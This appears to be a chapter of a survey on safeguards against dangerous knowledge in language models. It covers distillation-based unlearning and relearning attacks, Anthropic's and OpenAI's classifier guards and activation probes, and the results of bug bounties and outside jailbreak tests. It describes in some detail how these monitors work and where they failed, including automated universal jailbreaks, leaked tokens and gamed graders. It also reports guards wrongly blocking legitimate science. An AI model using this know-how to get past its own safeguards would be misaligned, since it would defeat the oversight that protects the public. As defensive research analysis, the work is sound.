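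Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The model being copied is the teacher and the new one is the student. For each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability p(w) to every possible next word w, and the student learns to bring its own probabilities q(w) closer by minimising

Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

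This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the developer has trained the teacher to give every word about the same probability whenever its input is Korean. The student matches it best by doing the same, and those probabilities don't indicate which word a Korean speaker would have used. The teacher's weights may still contain Korean grammar, but the student has no access to them.

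Suppose the detective-novel publisher has a clerk who knows who the murderer is in every book and has promised never to tell. A trainee learns the job by copying the clerk's replies to customers. The trainee becomes just as helpful and discreet but, having never learned the endings, can't be bribed to reveal them.

Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, using a 100-million-weight model meant to forget Korean and a 300-million-weight model meant to forget multiplication and division. They attacked each model with up to 500 steps of fine-tuning at ten different learning rates, and reported the attacker's best result at each point. Distillation slowed relearning in every case, and some of the distilled models learned the material at almost the same pace as a model trained on filtered data.

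The results depended on the teacher. The best arithmetic teacher answered 80% of addition and subtraction problems correctly, down from 88% before unlearning, but only 1% of multiplication and division problems. The teacher produced with RMU was worse, scoring 62% and 7%, and its student resisted relearning less well. Similarly, *DUET* (2026) found that a student copying a teacher that had unlearned too aggressively failed to unlearn properly and lost general knowledge.

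Omitting dangerous text from the distillation data would not adequately replace suppressing the teacher's dangerous knowledge. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026), which is not about unlearning, found that students can pick up a teacher's knowledge of subjects absent from their own training data. That knowledge was often fragile, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a student learns only what the developer intended.

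### Damaging the model instead of starting again

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining the model a second time. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the suppressed model and using it as its own student. They call this Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, or UNDO. The developer first suppresses the unwanted knowledge, then alters every weight:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) θ(suppressed) + αβN

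Here θ stands for the weights and N for random numbers of the kind used to start a new model. The setting α controls how much of the old model is lost, and β controls the strength of the noise. For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 that drew a random number of −0.20 would become

0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.20) = 0.188

Most of the change at these settings comes from shrinking the weights, not from adding noise. When α and β are both 1, nothing of the old model remains. Finally, the developer repairs the damaged copy by training it to imitate the suppressed model. In the experiments, training stopped when the copy had regained 95% of the suppressed model's ability on the material it was meant to keep, or had gone through the training data once.

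Imitation is meant to restore the visible abilities but not the hidden ones. More damage gave more protection but took longer to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even a damage level of α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 before protection improved much.

At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of filtered retraining with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also required labelling only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. The saving in computation is probably smaller than this, because Lee and colleagues counted training steps, and each step of distillation also requires running the teacher. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model takes about a third as much computation as training it on the same text, which would remove at least half of the saving. A company that was going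 to distil its model anyway would need little extra computation, because it would only have to add the unlearning step beforehand.

### What happened on a two-billion-parameter model

Korean and arithmetic are very different from weapons knowledge, and the attacks in these tests were short. Five hundred steps on Korean used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the original training data. Shilov and colleagues' attack on the masked model was far larger by that measure, so the two sets of step counts can't be compared directly.

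Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model with about two billion weights, and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. They tried several fine-tuning attacks with different data and learning rates. Some attacks first shrank and perturbed the weights a little, much as UNDO does. In every comparison, the model relearned more slowly after UNDO than after unlearning alone.

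It also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Other methods designed to resist relearning achieved a similar balance between durability and general ability, so it no longer had the clear advantage seen with smaller models. More damage would have given more protection, but the model could not recover from it.

| Damage to Gemma (α) | MMLU accuracy after repair |
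|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The last figure is no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair. They could distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google used to train Gemma. At α = 0.6, their small models needed 20% to 35% of their pretraining data to recover. If the same proportion held for Gemma, the repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, well over a thousand times as many as they used. A large company could afford that, so the explanation is plausible, but nobody has published the experiment.

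MMLU may also miss part of the damage. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student can keep its teacher's headline score while losing other abilities that made the teacher reliable. A developer would need to check those abilities separately before releasing a distilled model.

The main claim for distillation is that its result is as hard to reverse as that of retraining on filtered data, but this has not yet been tested against adaptive attacks. Lee and colleagues had filtered models to compare with their small distilled models, but varied little besides the learning rate when attacking them. They adapted their attacks more on Gemma, but had no filtered Gemma for comparison and could only attack a lightly damaged version.

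### Attacks that nobody seems to have tried

No outside team appears to have published an attack on a masked or distilled model. An attacker could try the weight rewriting that Rosati and colleagues used to make a filtered model relearn faster. A fair test would apply the same rewriting to the filtered model used for comparison, then check whether it and the safeguarded model still relearn at similar rates.

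Shilov and colleagues also expect their models to be as vulnerable as filtered ones to an attacker who puts the missing knowledge in the prompt. The problem may grow as models become better at working out missing facts. In an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' method, one participant replied that the developer of a closed model could monitor what users supply and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. The attacker would also need computing power to feed in millions of tokens of virology. With an open-weight model, the need for computing power is the only one of these obstacles that remains.

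## How classifier guards are built

A classifier guard blocks conversations that would bring out a model's dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model, whereas filtering, masking and distillation are meant to produce a model that lacks it. This approach suits a company with a closed model because it can update the guard without retraining the model.

Anthropic calls its guards Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues described a successor that uses far less compute.

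### Turning written rules into training examples

Developers train a guard on labelled examples. If a developer relied on real conversations, it would have to collect and label new ones for each new threat it discovered. Anthropic instead starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the guard should allow and block. Anthropic's announcement gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The rules for chemical weapons even classify forging an identity card as harmless, because this guard is meant to block only chemical weapons content and forgery is left to other safeguards.

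A language model without refusal training writes prompts for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. To add variety, the developers translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless text, which comes from outside contractors and not from customer conversations.

Adding examples generated from the harmless rules improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. A likely reason is that developers set a detector's threshold, the score above which it blocks a request, according to how many harmless requests they are willing to block. A detector that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to stay within that limit, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

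Like the detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke, Anthropic's classifiers learn from known attacks, but they are much larger models. Sharma and colleagues found that performance generally improved with classifier size, the amount of training data and the number of ways they varied that data.

### Checking the prompt and then the answer

The 2025 system used two classifiers. The input classifier checked the prompt and could block it before the model answered. It also blocked attempts to set up a code with the model, since a detector that checked only answers might fail to interpret a coded answer.

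After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes the threshold. This lets users read an answer as it appears, but a late stop could leave an attacker with the part they wanted. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They took the answers that the output classifier had blocked, cut each one off where the system would have stopped it, and found harmful information in 117 of the shortened answers, or about 1.2% of all the attempts.

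The software around the classifiers also has to work. During a bounty on an earlier prototype, an error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 synthetic attacks that sought information about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the attacks' success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The attacks were a fixed set, so this result alone would leave the guard "not yet tested" against people who adapt to it.

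The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. They also increased computation by 23.7%. Most of the increase came from processing prompts, because the average exchange had about 19,300 input tokens and only 600 output tokens.

### Reading the answer together with the prompt

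Classifiers that check prompts and answers separately can miss harm that is only apparent when the two are read together. If a reader asks the detective-novel chatbot whether the vicar did it, the answer "yes" gives away the culprit, but a classifier that sees only the answer can't detect this. Attackers found ways to get answers that looked harmless without the prompt. They also spread requests across long prompts so that no single part looked harmful.

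Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange" classifier. It reads the prompt first, then repeatedly checks the growing answer together with the prompt. This also helps against requests split into pieces, because the model often has to put them together before it can answer, and the classifier then reads the assembled text.

The change needed no new kind of training, since the existing input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges. In human testing, it more than halved the rate at which attackers found serious vulnerabilities. But it used 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to read the answers too.

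### Escalating suspicious exchanges

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of the expensive one. The cheap classifier reads every exchange and passes on about 10% of them. It costs about a third as much to run, so the two together cost

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

of what it would cost to run the expensive classifier on everything. The cheap stage accounts for 77% of that total.

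This arrangement, called a cascade, works because the first stage doesn't refuse anything. A false alarm there uses a little extra computation and the user never notices it, so the developer can set a low threshold and use a less accurate model. The second stage never checks an attack that the first stage misses, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections.

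The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of that reduction, because a newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software would have cut compute threefold on their own.

### Reading the guarded model's activations

Since the first stage was now most of the cost, the next step was to replace it with something almost free. The guarded model already computes activations at every layer to write its answer, and a guard can reuse them. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple detector that calculates

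p(t) = σ(w · a(t) + b)

Here a(t) is the list of activations at token t, w is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns this total into the probability that the exchange is harmful. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 27 billion weights. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

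The basic probe gives too many false alarms because a single odd token can produce a very high score. Training therefore averages the scores over 16 consecutive tokens. Suppose one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2. The score of 8 alone would give a probability of over 99.9%, but the average of −1.4 gives about 20%. Once the probe is in use, a running average serves the same purpose, and the system has to store only one number.

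They also changed how training counts the probe's errors. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for rating those paragraphs harmless. If another exchange began with the same paragraphs and stayed harmless, the probe would learn to give them an uninformative 50% probability of harm.

Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token in proportion to e^(z/τ), where z is the averaged total and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high totals. They set τ to 1. If an exchange had only three positions, with averaged totals of −3, 0 and 3, their errors would get these weights:

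| Averaged total | Probability of harm | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% |

The weighting barely penalises the probe for rating the opening of a harmful exchange harmless, provided it gives a high score once the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, the weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm. This suits a guard that stops an answer at the first alarm, because it can't reverse that decision.

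On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the cascade's low-compute classifier and almost as well as the high-compute one.

### Why a probe and a classifier make different mistakes

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The system then combines their scores:

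final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining a probe with a separate classifier would achieve little if both missed the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared how the detectors ranked recorded exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking and the separate classifier's differed more than the rankings of two separate classifiers did, although all were trained on similar data.

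The likely reason is that the classifier and the probe work from different evidence. A separate classifier has only the text to interpret. The probe uses the guarded model's activations, which the model computes while interpreting the prompt and preparing an answer. If an attacker disguises a request well enough to confuse the classifier, the guarded model still has to understand it to give a useful answer, and its activations may show what the request is about. Suppose the classifier gives such an exchange a score of −1, which on its own means a 27% probability of harm, and the probe gives it 3. The combined score is 1.2, which means a 77% probability.

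The probe can only add up activations that the guarded model computes for other purposes, whereas developers can train every weight in a classifier to separate permitted chemistry from forbidden chemistry. This may be why the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. That is plausible, but circuit breaking also relied on activations, and attackers eventually broke it with prompts alone. The combined score also doesn't help if the probe's score is too low to escalate the exchange.

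### What the final system costs and blocks

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records a guard's decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. The table compares all four designs, with the compute used by Anthropic's rebuilt version of the two-classifier system set at 100.

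| System | Computing cost | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

It also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The new design doesn't account for all of that drop, because the rebuilt version of the old one refused only 0.073%. From that baseline, refusals fell by about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the cascade it replaced. Much of the drop from 0.38% to 0.073% probably came from stricter limits on false alarms. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues allowed false alarms on up to 5% of one set of ordinary single-prompt conversations, while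 Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to flag 0.1% of conversations from the same public collection.

However, the 0.38% figure was for a guard covering only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same methods to cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, the guard blocked about 1.74% of traffic. The newer system also covers all four, so in that respect the comparison with 0.38% understates the improvement.

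### The threshold at a million exchanges a day

Blocking even a small percentage of exchanges affects many people on a large service. If a company handles one million exchanges a day and nearly all those it blocks are harmless, blocking 0.38% of exchanges stops about 3,800 harmless ones a day, and blocking 0.05% stops about 500.

The probe shouldn't make the decision alone at its screening threshold. By the same arithmetic, it would block 55,000 exchanges a day, over 99% of which the second stage clears.

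The prototype in Anthropic's first bounty refused about 44% of traffic because its developers had put robustness first. Few people would pay for a service that refused so often.

The rarity of real attacks makes the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms worse. Suppose 20 of the million exchanges are serious attempts to get weapons advice, and the guard blocks 19 of them along with 500 harmless ones. About 96% of the blocked exchanges are then harmless. If the company had to raise the refusal rate to 0.38% to catch the last attacker, it would block 3,300 more harmless exchanges. That could be worthwhile if the attack might lead to mass deaths, but a single block would be very weak evidence that a user meant harm.

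### OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI also checks content in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of the monitor for GPT-5, in which a fast classifier first decides whether the content is related to biology. If necessary, a second classifier that uses more compute then examines the content.

Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of harm, whereas OpenAI's checked for a topic. Filtering by topic is easier because it doesn't require judging intentions, and an attacker gains nothing at that stage by making a biology question sound innocent, though disguising the topic might work better. A topic filter also sends harmless questions, such as students' homework about cells, to the second stage, so it uses more compute on a service with many biologists.

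OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's design. It added activation classifiers for sensitive subjects to two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and kept them for its next flagship model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the system pauses the answer when the model's activations suggest harmful content may be coming, and runs a separate check before the user receives more. The same basic monitor covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

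OpenAI also trains the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, and does this separately from training the classifiers so that one attack is less likely to defeat both. Anthropic combined a probe with a classifier for the same reason.

### How much falls on legitimate scientists

A common objection to these guards is that they mostly obstruct legitimate science, and Sharma and colleagues' own tests of the 2025 system support it. Among 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection, the classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% that the model itself hadn't refused, about nine times the increase in refusals on general traffic.

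The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A chemist doing advanced work could therefore find the guard a serious nuisance, even though most customers never encountered it.

Sharma and colleagues reply that the classifiers didn't understand enough chemistry, and that better ones will make fewer of these mistakes. Larger classifiers did generally flag fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same level of robustness, but that level was only 20%, far below what a developer would want in a product. The improvement might be different at a realistic setting. They also reduced false alarms by looking at what a classifier wrongly blocked, adding those subjects to the harmless rules and retraining it. The 2026 system's low average false-alarm rate is encouraging, but it doesn't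 resolve the objection, because chemists are a small part of the traffic and the probe did worse on harmless science.

OpenAI's figures show a similar conflict in refusal training, before any monitor intervenes. On its biology tests, the share of safe responses to the most dangerous prompts rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% for Astra. The share of harmless prompts refused also doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. The prompts include attacks and artificial examples, so the rates for ordinary biologists are different.

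OpenAI also varies Astra's safeguards by user. It can apply stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk, and it gives approved organisations more freedom. The effect is clearest in cybersecurity, where defenders sometimes need to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra normally completed 2.4% of such requests, but 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's arrangement for authorised defensive work. This kind of scheme helps only the users OpenAI approves, and an attacker who takes over an approved account gets the same freedom.

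## What bounties and later attacks showed about classifiers

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack several versions of its classifiers and published the counts, so the public record on these classifiers is unusually detailed.

### Anthropic's first bounty

Before publishing its classifier design in January 2025, Anthropic ran a two-month bounty on a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single prompting strategy that got detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, professional testers and newcomers, and described the prototype's architecture to them.

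About 183 of those invited were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs and participants' own reports to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually quotes the cautious end of that range, "over 3,000 hours". The central estimate is about 26 hours per active participant, so the bounty tested many short attempts better than long ones.

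Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Participants submitted 113 reports, and nine of these showed the guarded model answering more than six questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None showed it answering more than five in detail similar to the unguarded model's.

One report seemed to show a complete success, but the attack had benefited from the software error that let text through after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because the classifiers had not failed. That is fair for judging the classifiers, but an attacker benefits whichever part of the system lets the answer out.

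### How the graders marked answers

Language models marked the answers against checklists drawn from an unguarded model's answers, and the pass mark was half the unguarded model's average score.

Suppose the detective-novel publisher graded leaks this way, with a checklist of the murderer, the weapon, the motive and the false alibi. An answer that gave only the murderer's name would ruin the book but not count as a leak, while one that gave the weapon and the alibi would count even though the ending would still be a surprise.

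Many of the answers that passed in the bounty seem to have had little value. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that collected points through volume. They believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. This is a company's assessment of its own test, and they acknowledge that the checklists may have led to some scores being too high and others too low.

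For most of the bounty, the rules helped participants by letting them resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. A novice who couldn't check the science wouldn't have that help. But the rules also gave participants no financial reason to improve an answer beyond half the detail, since that was enough to earn full payment.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a random tenth of the participants' queries against different combinations of safeguards. A model with no safeguards gave passing answers to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had altered the questions so heavily to get past the safeguards. Refusal training lowered this to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. On these queries, at least, the classifiers provided nearly all the protection.

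### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model.

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It called another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the prompt for some other questions. It decided the other two did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

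If the demonstration had lasted only five days, Anthropic could have reported that the guard survived it. Prize money may also have affected the result, since Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day. It eventually paid the four winners $55,000.

The automated grader was imperfect here too, refusing to mark about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader properly would have changed 0.26% of all results, and regraded two participants who had stopped one question short of finishing.

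Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier for attackers than a real attack would be. Participants got immediate feedback from the grader on whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could have investigated suspicious users and patched the weakness. These are good reasons to expect a maintained service to last longer, though the classifiers alone, in one fixed version, lasted less than a week.

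### Whether a universal bar hides partial failures

Four people got detailed answers to every question in the demonstration, though people usually cite the single universal jailbreak. Someone who wanted the answers would hardly mind using several prompts to get them.

The first bounty raises the same problem. When answers needed only half the detail to count, participants answered the hardest question in four reports and the easiest in over 30. Together, they answered all ten questions, although no single report contained answers to all of them. A group that shared its methods might have done considerably better than any of its members.

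Calling a jailbreak "non-universal" can also make a serious incident sound minor. Willison (2026) noted on his blog in June that Anthropic had classed the jailbreak that prompted a US government response as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

Sharma and colleagues chose the bar with a particular attacker in mind, a novice trying to carry out a long scientific process. Such a novice can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one and needs detailed help with nearly every step. Even with all their reports combined, the most successful participant got the model to answer only six of the ten questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would.

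They turned this into a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, and otherwise gets partial information. If partial information is useless and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all N steps is

0.6^N

This is about 22% for three steps and 0.6% for ten. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a similar argument about cybersecurity, where a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attack would take much more effort.

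The argument is weaker for experts, who may need help with only one or two steps. Independence between questions is also doubtful, since a prompt that works on one will often work on similar ones. Requiring a universal jailbreak is therefore reasonable for a claim about novices, provided the developer also publishes partial results, as Sharma and colleagues did.

Some newer schemes record more than whether a jailbreak was universal. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, proposed a common rating for jailbreaks used in cyber attacks. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains, evaluators would give each jailbreak separate scores from zero to three for the capability it adds, the range of tasks it works on, how easy it is to deploy and how easy it is to discover. A narrow jailbreak that gives attackers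 an important new capability would still be recorded, with a low score for range. The Forum is still collecting comments and advises against relying on the draft for now.

### Did the newer guards do better?

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published results for four successive designs. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as jailbreaks that got passing answers to more than five of eight questions.

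| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | Time participants reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 27 hours on average for the four that answered all eight questions |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 33 hours on average |
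| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 30 hours |

The rate falls by almost three-quarters from the oldest system to the newest, but the counts are small. If the newest system were no better than the oldest, testers should have found about

198,000 × 13/695,000 ≈ 3.7

vulnerabilities in it. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a steady rate, the chance of finding one or none when the expected number is 3.7 is

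e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

So a guard with no improvement would have produced a result this good about 12% of the time, or about 15% after allowing for uncertainty in the estimate of the oldest system's rate.

The evidence for the last change, from the cascade to the probe, is weaker still. At the cascade's rate, testers would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none nearly half the time. The probe clearly reduced the compute needed to run the guard, but it is unknown whether it also made the guard harder to beat.

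The earlier decision to read the answer together with the prompt has better support. The three systems that do this had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries combined, while the one that doesn't had 13 in 695,000. If all four systems had the same true rate, a gap at least this large in favour of the three would appear by chance 4% to 5% of the time. This is moderate evidence of an improvement, weakened by other differences between the bounties.

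For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with their checklists, and stopped charging queries against participants' credits. They also raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000 and paid extra for answers with at least three-quarters of the detail an unguarded model gives. These changes should have helped testers find serious jailbreaks. But the team also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting a jailbreak that worked on six of the eight. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

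The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. Free queries alone could also have lowered the rate, if participants sent more queries for each idea they tried.

The reported times also need care, because participants estimated their own hours and the averages include only those who succeeded. The 27-hour average shows that some people beat the two-classifier system in less than a working week. It isn't an estimate of how long a typical attacker would need, since most participants never succeeded.

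### What specialists found

Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade after bounty participants had failed to. Cunningham and colleagues do not say who these experts were or how many hours they spent.

Anthropic wrote in its public post that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for the final system, which included the probe. That was consistent with the paper, but the post did not mention that experts had succeeded against the previous design. Someone who read only the post would have had less reason to suspect that a bounty with no successful entries can miss attacks that specialists find.

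Specialists had been attacking these classifiers for some time. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute said the institute had found a number of attacks on Anthropic's classifiers and on OpenAI's systems, then worked with the companies to fix the weaknesses.

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's deployed classifiers for about $330 and 660,000 queries, on accounts exempt from bans. The attack also beat GPT-5's input classifier for about $210 and 800,000 queries.

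Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. The attack used more queries than all bounty participants combined had sent to the cascade, which suggests that bounties had tested classifiers against human ingenuity far more thoroughly than against large-scale automated search.

The $330 covers only running the attack. The institute spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute withheld some details and all of the code, and both companies developed specific countermeasures before publication. An ordinary customer would probably lose the account long before sending 660,000 queries. For now, the attack is a threat mainly from skilled and well-organised groups, but it would become much easier for everyone else if somebody released a working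 version.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues found in May 2026 that 28 jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's benchmark performance by an average of 33.1%, but reduced that of the more capable Opus 4.6 by only 7.7%. Some defenders had hoped that a jailbreak complicated enough to beat a classifier would also degrade the model's answers, and two earlier attacks had lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions, one by about a third and the other by more than half. Zhu, Wang and colleagues advise developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a model is safe.

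### OpenAI's bounties and outside tests

OpenAI has run biology bounties since July 2025, when its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. Its successor, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), also had ten questions. It offered $25,000 for a universal prompt and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered with several prompts. The smaller prize was a sensible addition because it paid people to reveal successful attacks that needed more than one prompt.

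OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five. To win the main prize, a jailbreak prompt had to get all five answered in a new chat without triggering moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned the scheme into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

These announcements give the rules and rewards but not the number of participants, the hours they spent or the number of successful jailbreaks. Under the GPT-5.5 terms, a non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt and finding, so participants' silence is not evidence that they failed. The larger reward doesn't show whether anyone succeeded either. OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had won, or because someone had and the company wanted to find the next weakness.

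OpenAI has published more about attacks on its cybersecurity safeguards. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the AI Security Institute attacked these safeguards over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI repaired the system between rounds and worked to block the jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

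The institute had far more information than a customer would, including the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' label for each attempt in real time. An outsider would probably have needed longer. But the institute found a new jailbreak after every round of repairs, which suggests that the weakness extended beyond the individual prompts OpenAI fixed.

Four private testing organisations also spent more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that it addressed all their findings before launch, but does not say how many there were.

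OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. With blocking switched off and the best universal jailbreak from that search applied, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of hacking ability, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0% using the jailbreak. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it completed none using the same jailbreak. This shows that the repair worked against that attack, but not how well the repaired system would resist a new one.

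OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) makes a stronger claim for the company's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, describing it as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on internal and external testing. The overview doesn't give the number of attacks, the attack budget or the criterion for a successful attack, so the claim alone is not enough to judge whether the model's safeguards held up.

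### Verdicts by system and attacker

Every attacker in the table could only send prompts, although some had extra information or accounts that the company would not ban.

| System | Attackers | Best result against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype classifiers | 183 bounty participants | No full set of ten answers, setting aside the software error | Held within its test, while refusing 44% of traffic |
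| Guard in the public demonstration | 339 members of the public | One universal jailbreak in about 3,700 combined hours | Broken at a stated cost |
| Separate input and output classifiers, rebuilt | Bounty participants | Four full sets of answers at half detail | Broken at a stated cost |
| Exchange classifier | Bounty participants | One full set at half detail, after 100 hours | Broken at a stated cost |
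| Two-stage cascade | Bounty participants | No full set at similar detail | Held within its test |
| Two-stage cascade | Outside experts with automated tools | Universal jailbreaks | Broken at a stated cost |
| Probe and classifier combined | Bounty participants | No full set at half detail in 1,736 hours | Held within its test |
| Anthropic's deployed classifiers, early 2026 | AI Security Institute | Universal jailbreaks for $330, after months of development | Broken at a stated cost |
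| GPT-5's input classifier | AI Security Institute | Universal jailbreaks for $210, after the same development | Broken at a stated cost |
| GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards | AI Security Institute, with inside information | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Broken at a stated cost |
| OpenAI's biology safeguards | Bounty participants | No outcome in the announcements | None possible |

Two of these verdicts are debatable. One is "broken at a stated cost" for the rebuilt two-classifier system. If the claim is that the system stops skilled and determined people, the verdict should be "broken", because four of its jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours.

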